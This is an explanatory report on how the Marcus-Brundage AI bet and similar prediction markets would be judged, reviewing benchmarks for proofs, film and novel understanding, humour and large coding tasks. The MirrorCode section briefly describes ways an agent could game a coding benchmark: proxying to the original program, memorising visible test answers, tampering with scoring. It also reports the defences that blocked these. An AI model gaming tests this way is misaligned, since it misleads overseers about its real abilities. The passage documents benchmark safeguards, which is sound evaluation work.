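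Contamination probably does not explain the whole improvement. Marcus found that GPT-4o could draw a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top. It also handled two of Marcus's older examples that an Astral Codex Ten reader had altered, including a horse riding a cowboy. But when Alexander tried a longer prompt that combined a fox, lipstick, a basketball, a newspaper headline, a raven and a key, GPT-4o could not get it quite right. So the model had learned a general ability to combine a few elements, and still made mistakes with many. The bet tested only prompts with a few elements. For those, at least, Vitor's claim that the problem was AI-complete looks wrong, since nobody thinks GPT-4o is a human-level mind.

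The Manifold market *In 2028, will Gary Marcus still be able to get LLMs* uses nearly the opposite standard. It is about whether Marcus can still make language models commit egregious errors. Alexander needed one good picture out of ten, but here a few bad answers might be enough to count against AI, so the same model could easily pass one test and fail the other. This market is also harder to settle because it has no fixed list of prompts. One trader thought the result would be uncertain even on the evidence available at the time.

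### Twenty papers out of twenty

The proof task in the Marcus-Brundage bet had a different problem. It originally required AI to translate "arbitrary" proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a proof checker, a program that verifies every step, could accept. A critic could always look for a harder paper, and a single failure would be enough to show that AI had not met the target. Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, raised concerns about the challenge's structure and discussed them with Davis, who had framed it. Marcus and Brundage then added a footnote that softened the task.

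Under the amendment, judges will test the system on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and it must succeed on all 20. The papers can quote only theorems and definitions that are already in libraries of formal mathematics, or that a reader can trace back to those libraries through at most *N* additional pages of other papers. Marcus and Brundage left *N* to be announced.

The condition about libraries matters because most research proofs rely on earlier results. If a ten-page paper cites a theorem with a book-length proof that nobody has formalised, the system would have to translate that proof before it could finish the paper. The amendment mostly removes this extra work so that the task tests translation, but a large *N* would bring some of it back.

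The pass mark is still very demanding. If a system succeeds on each paper independently with probability *p*, its chance of succeeding on all 20 is *p*<sup>20</sup>.

| Success rate per paper | Chance of 20 out of 20 |
|---|---|
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.5% | 90% |

A system that translates 95% of suitable papers correctly would be extremely useful to mathematicians, but it would fail the test almost two times out of three. One weak area can also halve the chance of passing. A system that succeeds 99% of the time on each of the 20 papers has an 82% chance of passing. If its success rate on just one of them drops to 50%, perhaps because that paper comes from a field with few formalised examples, its chance of passing falls to 41%.

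A pass would be good evidence, but it wouldn't show that the system is perfect. A system that succeeds on 86% of papers would still get 20 out of 20 about one time in 20, so a single pass cannot rule out a failure rate of one paper in ten.

The amendment does not specify how many attempts the system gets, which could matter more than anything else. A proof checker rejects faulty proofs immediately, so a system can keep trying until one is accepted. Suppose it succeeds on 70% of its attempts. With one attempt per paper, it has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing. With five independent attempts per paper, it has a 95% chance. Real attempts are not independent, because a system that misunderstands an argument once will often misunderstand it again, but retries would still help a lot, and the bet's $1 million budget would cover many of them.

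A person also has to check that the formal theorem matches the one in the paper, because the proof checker confirms only that the formal proof establishes the formal theorem. A system could mistranslate a difficult theorem as an easy one and then prove the easy one.

### What "bug-free" means

Marcus's coding task is to write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description. Testers can show that a program has bugs, but they can almost never show that it has none, so the task is hard to grade as worded, even though the line count makes it look more precise than the novel task. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten also pointed out that people cannot consistently write 10,000 lines of bug-free code.

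Manifold's *In 2029, will any AI be able to construct "reasonably" bug-free code* drops the "bug-free" standard, which its author calls "silly" and "untestable", and instead requires at least 10,000 lines with no more bugs than a human programmer's version would have. The author admits that judging whether many small bugs are better or worse than a single serious one will come down to a subjective impression.

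The author also dropped Marcus's rule against gluing together existing libraries, finding its meaning unclear. Almost all professional software uses libraries, and the author wondered whether Marcus wanted 10,000 lines of assembly, the language closest to the machine's own instructions. Under the market's rules, AI may use libraries as much as a typical programmer does.

Later clarifications made the target easier still. The system may ask follow-up questions, run tests and submit several versions, as a hired consultant might. It has to manage typical projects that a median programmer at a large technology company could do, such as a website, but it is allowed to fail at highly secure code or an efficient optimising compiler, a program that translates other programs into fast machine code. This rewording makes the market possible to judge, but traders' 80% forecast now applies to a target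 considerably easier than Marcus's, so it is not the chance that he loses on this task.

Even the original's 10,000-line figure is less exact than it seems. A reader of Marcus and Brundage observed that 10,000 lines of Prolog, a very compact programming language, can express hundreds of times as much logic as the same number of lines of COBOL, a wordy business language. The reader also noted that an operating system kernel is far harder to write than a copy of the newsletter site Substack. Nobody in the thread had a good way to specify difficulty without dictating which program to write.

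Numbers can also change after people have started forecasting. The Manifold market with the $50 limit originally required a sophisticated 2,000-line program. Its author reduced the minimum to 500 lines on the day the market opened, according to Manifold's log of updates, but the title still has the old figure. The author also reserved the right to add requirements that were "implied but not stated", while promising to be extremely generous to the AI in close cases.

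Sometimes the people running a question cancel it. In *When will a free and public AI be able to write*, LordNPython (2023) asked Metaculus forecasters when a free AI would write working programs of 50,000 lines or more. Metaculus annulled the question a year later, so it will never have a result, regardless of what AI can do.

### Thresholds, panels and model judges

A numerical threshold on a benchmark leaves the least to argue about. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, two AI researchers, used several in a bet that AI would progress more slowly than some people expected. One condition, listed in Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, was a score above 80% on APPS, a set of programming problems, counting only the system's first answer. Anyone with the model and the problems can check that in an afternoon, and both sides of the bet will get the same number.

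Thresholds work only for abilities that a script can score. METR (2025), a research group that tests AI systems, describes automatic scoring as quick, reusable and free of human review. But some things are hard to score this way, such as the quality of a program's documentation, which METR notes is loosely structured prose. Most of the ten tasks in the Marcus-Brundage bet have the same problem. With a complete database of real cases, a script could count the invented ones in a legal brief, but it could not tell whether the brief was persuasive.

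Barnett and Besiroglu's conditions also require some judgement. Another condition is a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only if it is clear that the questions were not in the training data, which someone has to decide. They also included a robot that can "reliably" wash dishes, and "reliably" needs interpreting here just as it does in the novel task.

A panel of experts can assess the documentation, the brief and the novel, and can handle cases that nobody foresaw when writing the rules. Such cases come up often in commercial prediction markets. In an early 2026 *Mantic Monday* column on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described traders betting more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. Zelensky wore a jacket that might or might not have counted as one. Polymarket, which settles disputes by a vote among holders of a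 cryptocurrency, eventually decided that it did not. A menswear expert said that the jacket met the technical definition of a suit, but that most people would not think of it as one.

Following the letter of the rules can be worse than using discretion. Kalshi, another prediction market, promised to settle a question on the size of the Oscars audience when a major news source published a figure. *The New York Times* published one within minutes and a higher, correct one the next day, but Kalshi used the first. Alexander thinks no set of rules can cover everything that could happen, even though the people who run these markets work obsessively on the wording. Marcus and Brundage presumably gave their judges wide discretion for the same reason.

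When judges have discretion, nobody knows the verdict in advance, and two competent panels might disagree. Surge AI's evaluators had full instructions and only one sentence to compare with each picture, but they still split evenly over a bell. A Pulitzer-level novel gives judges much more to disagree about. Marcus and Brundage's terms do not specify the number of judges or what happens if they are divided on a task. With a pass mark of eight out of ten, one tied vote could decide the bet.

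Who sits on the panel also matters, although a judge with a stake in the result is not necessarily biased. Alexander ruled in his own favour in 2022, and outsiders had to correct him. Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) reports that Litt bet Besiroglu in March 2025 that by 2030 AI would not be able to independently write papers as good as the best few of 2025. Litt gave Besiroglu odds of 3 to 1, and he himself decides whether the papers are good enough. The AI's work must cost about as much as a human expert's. By February 2026 Litt expected to lose, even though he could in principle keep finding fault with the papers until 2030.

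Panels are also slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use model judges to grade open-ended answers. Deng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs*, tested how well a model judge did on novels. They chose 16 recent books, most published after January 2025 so that the models being tested could not have trained on them. They split each book into short chunks, and GPT-4o listed the important facts in each chunk, from the main theme to small details, and wrote questions about them. Eight models then received whole novels and answered with short summaries. GPT-4o graded each summary against the facts from the relevant chunk, so it never had to keep track of an entire novel.

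Three graduate students, whom Deng and colleagues treated as experts, checked samples of GPT-4o's work and settled their own disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o agreed with them over 90% of the time. It was more accurate than crowd workers and cost as little as 1/25 of the price of an existing automatic grader.

Experts agreed with GPT-4o 99.3% of the time when it accepted a fact as faithful to the text, and 90.3% of the time when it accepted a fact as significant enough to include. Significance is more a matter of taste than faithfulness is, and whether an obituary is engaging or a screenplay deserves an Oscar is even more so. On those questions, experts would probably agree less often with a model judge and with each other. GPT-4o was also one of the eight models tested, so it graded its own summaries on questions it had written. The students' checks make serious favouritism less likely,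 but an independent judge would have been better.

A small error rate in the judge can also have a large effect if the pass mark is strict. Suppose a model judge wrongly rejects 5% of correct answers. A system that answers every question correctly would then have only a 36% chance of scoring 20 out of 20. If the pass mark were 80% on a test of 500 questions, the same system would score about 95% on average and pass easily. Model judges therefore suit long tests with some room for error. For a short test that requires a perfect score, people would have to recheck every rejected answer, and a sample of the accepted ones in case the judge was too lenient.

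## Can AI follow a film or novel it has never met?

The film and novel tasks in the Marcus-Brundage bet each combine several abilities, and researchers have tested some of these abilities much more than others. They have tests for plot, motives and beliefs, and a recent one for how characters change over a film. No test covers twists separately, but questions about who knows what, and when, cover much of what a viewer needs to follow one. There is much less evidence on jokes and spoiler-free summaries.

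Contamination is also a problem for all of these tests, since a model's training data may include the Wikipedia article and thousands of reviews of a famous story.

### Sixty-one old Hollywood films

In *Evaluating Multimodal Narrative Understanding of Popular Hollywood Films*, Bamman, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested models on 61 films from 1929 to 1963, including *His Girl Friday*, *A Star Is Born* and *All Quiet on the Western Front*. Each was among the hundred highest-earning films of its year. The team chose films that were probably out of copyright so that studios would be unlikely to have the test taken down.

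Seven of the researchers watched the films in full and wrote questions with four possible answers. Some questions require only careful observation, such as which character smokes. Others are about motive, such as why Charles does not leave the scene straight after murdering Meinike. A third group is about viewpoint. When Norma tells Michael how much she loves him, is she or the audience the first to see Dr Besant enter the room? Viewpoint matters for twists, which often depend on the audience knowing more or less than the characters do.

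Before running the test, Bamman and colleagues checked how much models could answer from memory. They gave Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 the original 779 questions with only the title and year of each film. The models scored 39.4%, 40.7% and 38.8%, compared with 25% for random guessing.

To remove this advantage, the team ranked the questions by how many of the three models had answered them correctly without the film. They built the final test starting with the questions that all three had missed, and stopped at 628 questions, when the models' average reached 25%. They discarded 39% of the questions about how a film depicts gender and social groups, but only 13% of those about its settings. This makes sense, since critics write a lot about gender in old films and very little about where the scenes take place.

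In the main experiment, Bamman and colleagues varied what they gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and six smaller open models.

| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 26.6% | 25.2% | 22.1% |
| A transcript of the dialogue | 48.1% | 39.2% | 36.9% |
| 256 still frames, no sound | 39.3% | 34.2% | – |
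| Written descriptions of still frames | 46.0% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| Written descriptions of one-minute clips with sound | 58.9% | 48.1% | 45.9% |
| The whole film with sound | 61.1% | – | – |

The best score was 61.1%. For comparison, team members watched ten of the films, rewinding when they wanted to, and correctly answered 82.0% of 133 questions that they had not written. Some of their mistakes came from ambiguous options and others from scenes that are easy to miss.

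People and models probably answered slightly different questions. The human sample had about 13 questions per film, which matches the original set better than the final one, so people may have answered some questions that the models never saw. This cannot explain the whole gap, because Gemini 3 Flash would have scored about 69% on the original set even if it had answered all 151 discarded questions correctly.

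Sound made a large difference. Gemini 3 Flash scored 22 points higher with the whole film than with 256 silent frames, while giving other models more frames barely helped. Dialogue probably accounts for most of this gain, since Gemini scored 48.1% with the transcript alone. Adding the pictures, music and tones of voice raised its score by another 13 points. Four open models designed for hour-long videos received 64 silent frames each and did no better than guessing.

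Models did almost as badly when a scaffold let them search the film for relevant frames, and none scored above 29%. The search tool matched pictures to words, so it could not find anything a character had said.

Memory does not seem to explain the scores that remained after the filtering. If it did, models should have done better on films with more web pages about them, but they did slightly worse.

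The more serious limitation is that the film test used only Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, the cheaper, faster versions of their makers' systems. The three stronger models were tested only in the memory check, without being shown a film. So 61.1% is a minimum for what AI could do in 2026, and the strongest models might score much higher.

### Movie Facts and Fibs

An earlier test found a gap of about the same size. *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Movies?* (Zaranis, Farinhas and colleagues, 2025) introduced Movie Facts and Fibs, a set of 868 pairs of claims about 53 films. One claim in each pair is true and the other is a plausible falsehood. The model judges each claim separately and gets credit only if it is right about both, so guessing scores 25%.

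Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 22 models, got 63.8% of the pairs right using still frames and subtitles. People got 84.1% after watching each film once and answering from memory, without notes. These conditions are much closer to ordinary film-watching than those in Bamman and colleagues' human test.

Zaranis and colleagues also chose obscure films with few online reviews, but this did not keep prior knowledge out. Bamman and colleagues report that Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 66.3% of individual claims correctly when it had only a film's title and date, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. With frames and subtitles, it judged 79.8% correctly. It therefore achieved more than half of its advantage over guessing without the film. Some of that may have come from the claims themselves rather than from memory, since a made-up event can sound less likely than a real one.

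The experiment also suggests why models struggle with films. For some claims, the researchers supplied frames from only the relevant scene, and most of the models tested this way improved. The models could use the frames but had trouble finding the right ones in an hour and a half of film.

### Logan's trust in Wade

A model can answer multiple-choice questions by elimination and judge true-or-false claims correctly by luck. The bet's judges will presumably ask open questions about recent films. *LF-VIDEOQA* (Shaar, Thymes and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to that, with 6,327 questions about 94 films released in 2023 or later, including *Barbie*, *Oppenheimer* and *Sinners*.

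All the questions test theory of mind, which here means keeping track of what characters know and believe. This suits a test of long films because a character's beliefs depend on everything they have seen or heard so far, so a single scene rarely contains the answer. The average question draws on four scenes spread over 23 minutes.

One question about *Deadpool & Wolverine* is "At Wade's apartment, how has Logan's trust in Wade evolved since recruitment?" Logan, also known as Wolverine, comes from a ruined world. Thirty-five minutes into the film, Wade, who is Deadpool, assures him that an agency in charge of timelines, the TVA, can put it right. At minute 61, Wade admits he isn't sure it can. At minute 112, Logan sees the TVA decline to rewrite his past. A good answer has to connect events across 83 minutes, and no scene contains both the false belief and its correction.

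Shaar and colleagues built the questions automatically. One language model worked through each screenplay, recording what every character saw, was told, wrongly believed and later revised. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then wrote questions and rubrics from these records and checked each claim against the screenplay. The rubrics contain core claims, which a complete answer must make, and context claims, which are background that an answer may leave out but must not contradict.

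A model judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, decides whether an answer asserts, contradicts or omits each claim. Three numbers follow:

- recall = core claims asserted ÷ all core claims
- precision = claims asserted ÷ (claims asserted + claims contradicted)
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall measures completeness and precision measures correctness. F1 combines them and is low if either one is low.

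Suppose the three events in Logan's story are the core claims. A model answers that Logan believed Wade's promise and later learned that Wade didn't know whether it was true. The model has asserted two of the three claims and contradicted none, so its recall is 2/3, its precision is 1 and its F1 is 0.8. If it had added that the TVA restored Logan's world, it would have contradicted the third claim, and its precision and F1 would both fall to 2/3.

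If it had added a scene in which Logan rescues Wade from a shipwreck, its score would not have changed, because the judge ignores anything that is not on the rubric. The bet's film task forbids invented details, so even perfect precision on this test would not show that a system meets that condition.

Here are the average results for Qwen3.6, an open model that the researchers ran in every condition:

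| What Qwen3.6 received | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenplay | 0.472 | 0.667 | 0.505 |
| Still frames and subtitles | 0.279 | 0.452 | 0.304 |
| Written descriptions of clips, and subtitles | 0.222 | 0.368 | 0.244 |
| Subtitles | 0.149 | 0.261 | 0.165 |
| Still frames | 0.086 | 0.172 | 0.099 |
| Written descriptions of clips | 0.013 | 0.041 | 0.016 |

Subtitles and frames were much more useful together than separately. To follow the moment when Logan learns that a promise was empty, a model needs the subtitles for the promise and the frames for the look on his face. Qwen3.6 scored 0.304 when it was given the frames and subtitles directly, but 0.201 with a scaffold that let it search the film for evidence.

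The researchers built the questions from the screenplay, so it is the closest thing to an answer key that a model could get. Yet Qwen3.8, which scored best with a screenplay, had a recall of only 0.509. Shaar and colleagues conclude that models have trouble combining evidence from distant scenes even when they have all of it.

That is plausible, but the rubrics are also demanding. Another question about the same film is about how Wade's approach to Logan changes between their journey and a party at Wade's apartment. The rubric's two core claims are that Wade agrees to team up with Logan and that he later trusts Logan enough to follow his advice. Given descriptions and subtitles, Qwen3.6 answered that Wade moves from manipulation to respect and is finally ready to sacrifice himself. Many people who enjoyed the film would give a similar answer, but it scored zero because it made neither claim.

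Nobody knows how people would score, because the main results include no human viewers. Two annotators reviewed 150 of the questions. Both wanted to keep 83% of them, and both found 80% of the associated claims factually supported. So models may lose points for omitting some doubtful claims. The test is good for comparing systems, but a recall of 0.5 does not mean a system follows a film half as well as a person.

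Long developments seem harder for Qwen3.6 to follow than single moments. With frames and subtitles, its F1 was 0.44 on false beliefs held at a single moment, 0.33 on how one character's view of another changes, 0.25 on how a character's knowledge develops over the whole film, and 0.19 on the order in which a character discovers things. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A question about the order of discoveries has about four core claims, while one about a false belief has between one and two, so there is more for the model to leave out.

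Shaar and colleagues tested only open-weight models, which anyone can download and run: two Qwen models, Gemma 4, Keye-VL-1.5 and InternVL3.5. They used GPT-5.6 to write and grade the test but did not report a score for that model. Their findings therefore provide little evidence about the best systems a judge could use in 2027.

The films are recent, which reduces contamination but doesn't rule it out. *Barbie* and *Oppenheimer* have been widely discussed since 2023, and the main results do not include a check using titles alone. Qwen3.6's near-zero score from descriptions of clips suggests that it was not relying much on memory, although the score may understate what it had memorized, since most of those answers were heavily hedged.

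### Paired claims about new novels

Novels are easier than films for a language model in that they are entirely text, so nothing is lost in turning pictures into words. Many models can also take in a complete novel at once.

*One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test of whether models follow a new novel. The benchmark, NoCha, contains 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 recent works of fiction. Readers of the books wrote the claims, and the two claims in a pair differ as little as possible. A model receives the whole book and one claim, and decides whether the claim is true. Movie Facts and Fibs later adopted this format.

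One pair of claims on NoCha's website is about the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that Nusis, despite her skills, cannot work out what type of portal a certain "reagents key" opens. The false claim is that her skills enable her to do so. To choose correctly, a reader has to realise that the "key" is actually a cure for a kind of poisoning, so searching the book for "reagents key" and "portal" would not be enough.

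Requiring both answers to be right makes the test much stricter. A model that calls every claim true gets half the claims right and none of the pairs. One that guesses at random gets 25% of the pairs. If a model's mistakes are independent, judging 80% of single claims correctly gets it 64% of the pairs, and it needs about 95% accuracy on single claims to get 90% of the pairs. The rule also gives no credit for recognizing that a claim would be plausible in a fantasy novel, because the false version is usually just as plausible.

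Models did poorly in 2024. According to figures quoted in *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026), they averaged 59.8% on claims that a single sentence in the book could settle and 41.6% on claims that required reasoning about the whole book. The second figure matters more because Karpinska and colleagues found that whole-book claim pairs made up the largest share of the test.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest. By August 2025, *PRELUDE* (Yu, Chung and colleagues, 2025) described the public part of NoCha as "largely conquered". It also cautioned that not all of the progress should be credited to better reading, because a model trained in 2025 may have seen reviews, fan discussions or the full text of a novel published in 2024. A benchmark of new novels therefore gets easier every year, even if models do not improve at reading, unless someone keeps replacing the books.

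*SagaScale* (2026), a benchmark of questions about full-length novels, uses the same kind of check as Bamman and colleagues. In one condition, models answer without the book so that researchers can measure their prior knowledge.

Fiction.liveBench instead varies the length of the story. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, it has 36 questions about 30 stories from Fiction.live, a site where amateur writers share their work. To answer them, a model must keep track of what characters know, when things happen and what the text implies. Each story comes in several versions, from the full original down to nearly the shortest text that keeps the key details. If a model answers a question correctly from the short version but wrongly from the long one, the length probably caused the error, rather than the difficulty of the inference. With only 36 questions, a single answer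 changes the score by almost three points, so small differences between models mean little.

### Right answers for bad reasons

Another weakness of true-or-false tests is that a correct answer can follow from a bad argument. To measure how often this happens, Yu and colleagues asked models and people whether an invented backstory for a character fits the character's novel. The backstories were new, so models could not have memorised the answers.

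One example is an invented past for Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, in which he joined the Jesuits, went to Goa and became an expert on poisons by secretly studying an ancient Indian medical text. This contradicts the novel, where Faria never shows any knowledge of medicine or poisons. A reader can notice the contradiction only by thinking about everything he does. In 88% of the 795 examples, the evidence comes from more than one part of the book.

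On a sample of 100 examples, people who knew the books well got 82% right. Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.7% right. When the researchers read the explanations and counted only correct answers with sound reasoning, the human score fell to 79% and Gemini's fell to 43%.

With two possible answers, random guessing could help produce a result like Gemini's. A system that reasoned to the correct answer 43% of the time and guessed otherwise would get about 71% right, close to Gemini's score. The model's explanations are an imperfect guide to how it reached its answers, but accuracy alone would have made it look much closer to human readers than it was.

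This experiment is weaker evidence about the bet's novel task than it first appears, because Gemini scored its 68.7% from memory, without the books. When the researchers supplied 40 relevant passages, its score fell to 63.3%. No condition gave a model the full text, as a judge of the novel task would. Most of the 13 books are also famous, and several are centuries old. Yu and colleagues showed that 2025 models could not reliably reason about novels from memory and excerpts, but they did not test whether models could follow a new novel from beginning to end.

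OpenAI's Deep Research, a system that searches the web and writes reports, answered 63% of the questions correctly, and 51% both correctly and with sound reasoning. It gave fewer correct answers than Gemini but had better reasons for them. This suggests that the bet's judges should ask a system to explain its answers and then read the explanations.

### Interpreting literature

The bet's task for novels includes what the text only implies, so it involves interpretation. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 236 open questions about language, logic and literature. Linguists, philosophers and literary scholars wrote the questions and ideal answers. Six of these experts then scored each response 0 for little or no successful analysis, 1 for a partial answer or 2 for a satisfactory one.

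Claude Fable 5 scored highest, with 72.3% of the available marks. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 64.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol got 59.9%. These models are much stronger than the ones in the film tests, but they still lost marks on many questions by leaving out part of the analysis or getting something wrong.

The models scored lower on literature than on logic. The 17 models averaged 35.1% on 40 questions of literary analysis, but this average understates what the best AI can do because it includes small models and two that had not been trained to answer questions and scored below 3% overall. In the category covering literature and textual analysis, the experts gave the three leading models full credit on just over half of the individual skills they graded.

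Some questions contain a trap. One quotes the speech in which Othello calls Desdemona "Excellent wretch" and asks how it shows his jealous suspicions, but he has none at that point, and "wretch" is a term of tenderness. Another presents Hamlet's soliloquy rewritten in the style of an AI chatbot and asks for an analysis. All 17 models scored zero because none adequately explained how the new style turned the speech into a parody. GPT-5.6 Sol took the passage as a possible sign of suicidal intent and offered crisis advice.

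Mistakes like these matter for fiction, where a familiar phrase or situation often turns out to mean something unusual. Foster and colleagues found that models tended to give a standard interpretation without checking it against the text. A novelist who writes an unreliable narrator or a false happy ending relies on readers to do that checking.

However, the benchmark is in some ways stricter than the bet. In one question, someone who has promised a long backstory gets the reply "Drop the lore man." This could mean "tell me everything" or "skip it", and a full answer must give both meanings. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned the second meaning but decided that the speaker wanted to hear the story. Plenty of people would do the same, and the bet requires only inferences that are clear to ordinary people. Foster and colleagues compared models' answers with experts' ideal answers and did not report scores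 for human readers, so it is unknown whether 72.3% is above or below what an ordinary adult would get.

The questions also use short passages or well-known works. A model can recognise a speech from *Othello* and explain it from memory, or misread it because it relies on the usual commentary. Neither result shows how well it would follow a 400-page novel published last week.

### Knowing when to laugh

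Humour is the least tested part of the film task. Bamman and colleagues' films include many comedies, such as the Marx Brothers' *Animal Crackers*, but none of their eight question categories is about jokes. One of Shaar and colleagues' questions comes closer by accident. It concerns Ken in *Barbie*, who thinks Barbie's flattery means she has submitted to him, when she is helping to trick him. A model that can explain Ken's mistake has identified what the joke depends on, but it might not be able to tell that the scene is funny.

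LALA has one question about why people laughed. Rob, who is wearing a bright blue shirt, gives Jane a gardener's phone number from memory. She asks where he got the number, and he says he picked it up in a vintage shop that morning. The joke works because "number" is also a colloquial word for a striking piece of clothing.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, missed this when it answered a reworded version of the question. It invented a vinyl record and said that Rob had given Jane the track number of a song about a gardener. One model judge, Qwen3 14B, gave this explanation full marks, while another, GPT-5.6 Sol, gave it zero. One joke cannot show how good AI is at humour, but the disagreement suggests that a weak model may be an unreliable judge for this part of the bet.

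Explaining a joke after someone has pointed it out is also easier than noticing it. The bet's wording is about timing, which would be fairly easy to test. Bamman and colleagues cite a 2026 database of stand-up comedy that combines text, audio, laughter and movement. Researchers could do something similar for film by recording several audiences at a new comedy and asking a system to mark the moments when people would laugh. Because audiences differ, the system should only have to match an audience about as well as another audience does.

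### Summaries without spoilers or inventions

Checking a summary for made-up details is straightforward in principle. A judge takes each statement in the summary and looks for support in the film or book. Deng and colleagues used a model to do roughly this for novels, but the summaries it graded answered specific questions, and there was no reason to hide the ending.

Avoiding spoilers is a different skill, because the system has to leave out true and important facts. It needs to know which facts must stay hidden for the story to work, and until when. A system that leaves out the last third of the plot will avoid most spoilers without understanding any of them, so a good test would also check that the summary usefully describes the story. The LF-VideoQA rubrics reward the opposite behaviour by penalising an answer for every core claim it omits.

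A strong language model that has understood a story can probably write a decent spoiler-free summary of it, because its training data includes a vast number of similar descriptions from the backs of books. Understanding the story is harder, particularly with films.

### How close the two tasks are to being met

The film task is still unproven. The best score on Bamman and colleagues' test is about 20 points below the human score. That test uses old films and multiple-choice questions, and the bet requires more. But the bet's judges can consider much stronger systems. Gemini 3 Flash took about 37 hours of running time to answer all 628 questions from the full films, which would use very little of the bet's suggested budget of $1 million per task. Judges could let the strongest model available watch a film many times, take notes and check its answers. Nothing in these experiments suggests that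 such a system would fail, but nobody has yet shown that it would match an ordinary viewer on a new film or laugh in the right places.

The novel task is closer to being met. Models had largely mastered the public part of NoCha by 2025, and the leading models of 2026 can write detailed, mostly sound interpretations of difficult passages. A strong model given the full text of a new novel can probably answer most of the questions an ordinary reader would ask, including many about motives and things left unsaid. The word "reliably" is most likely to count against Brundage. LALA's best model still lost more than a quarter of the marks, and readers who catch a system confidently misreading a joke or a narrator may not call it reliable, even if it is right nine times out of ten. The question-answering part of the novel task is probably met already if the judges ask for ordinary human reliability,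 but it is not met if they want almost no mistakes.

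## Can AI write a large, working program from a description?

AI agents now write programs many times longer than the 10,000 lines that the code task in the Marcus-Brundage bet requires. Most of the remaining difficulty is the requirement that the code be bug-free.

### The chance of no bugs

Suppose a system's code has an average of *d* defects per thousand lines, and every line is equally likely to contain one. Any given line is clean with probability 1 − *d*/1,000, so the chance that all 10,000 lines are clean is

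(1 − *d*/1,000)<sup>10,000</sup> ≈ exp(−10*d*)

| Defect rate | Expected defects in 10,000 lines | Chance of none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 lines | 10 | 0.005% |
| 1 per 2,000 lines | 5 | 0.7% |
| 1 per 10,000 lines | 1 | 37% |
| 1 per 100,000 lines | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 per million lines | 0.01 | 99% |

Human programmers rarely get near the bottom of this table. In the second edition of *Code Complete* (2004), the software engineer Steve McConnell gave an industry average of about 1 to 25 errors per thousand lines of delivered code, and cited a 1992 figure of about 0.5 for Microsoft's released applications. At Microsoft's rate, fewer than 1% of 10,000-line programs would have no bugs.

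A few teams have done far better. Charles Fishman's magazine article *They Write the Right Stuff* (1996) described the group that wrote the space shuttle's flight software. The last three versions each had 420,000 lines and one error. At that rate, a 10,000-line program would have a 98% chance of having no errors. But the group had 260 people and $35 million a year to spend on what was essentially one program.

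These figures are old and count only the errors that somebody found. The formula, by contrast, underestimates the chance of a clean program when defects cluster, because it assumes that they are spread evenly. At an average of one defect per 10,000 lines, it gives a 10,000-line program a 37% chance of being clean. If a system misunderstands one request in ten and makes ten mistakes in that program, the average is the same but 90% of its programs are clean. A system can also test and repair its code before delivering it, so only the remaining defects matter.

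Even so, read literally, the task requires a defect rate of about one per 100,000 lines, because the system has to succeed reliably. By McConnell's figures, an ordinary professional program of 10,000 lines would have 10 to 250 errors. Such a program might qualify under the Manifold market that replaced "bug-free" with a human standard, but it would fail under the bet's wording.

### MirrorCode

Most coding benchmarks use tasks too small to measure this ability well. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) lists several that cover only single functions, bug fixes or short puzzles. MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR and launched in June 2026, comes much closer because an agent has to rebuild an entire program without seeing its source code. All 25 programs run from the command line, so people use them by typing commands and reading the text output.

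One of the programs is gotree, a toolkit with more than 40 commands for working with evolutionary trees. The agent gets gotree's documentation and a set of example tests, and it can run gotree on any input and see the output. For example, it might delete a species from a tree, then try to delete one that isn't there and note the error message. It has no internet access, so it cannot look up the original code or download libraries, which are packages of ready-made code. MirrorCode therefore meets the bet's condition about libraries more strictly than most real projects would.

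The agent then plans and writes its own version. It can run the visible tests any number of times and fix whatever fails. When it submits the program, Epoch AI runs hundreds or thousands of tests, about a third of which, on average, the agent has never seen. The program's output has to match the original's exactly, including error messages. Only a program that passes every test counts as a solution.

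Epoch AI designed MirrorCode to block the obvious ways of cheating. An agent could write a thin wrapper that sends every command to the original program, so Epoch AI moves the agent's code to a separate environment that doesn't contain the original. The hidden tests catch any program that merely stores the answers to the visible ones. Scoring happens outside the agent's environment, so the agent can't tamper with the result. When Epoch AI told agents to cheat, none succeeded.

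One MirrorCode attempt cost $2,600 and ran for 19 days without human help, while many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task. Even so, $2,600 is less than 0.3% of the bet's suggested budget for a task.

Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a program of about 16,000 lines, in 14 hours for $251, according to Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of the 2,001 tests, but they did not solve the task, which requires passing every test. The test they failed involved a rarely used command for editing dates on a tree.

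They would also fail the bet as worded, because a program with one known bug is not bug-free. By professional standards, though, one known defect is excellent for a program of roughly this size, which would have at least 16 at McConnell's average rate. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, since years of use would uncover bugs that 2,001 tests miss.

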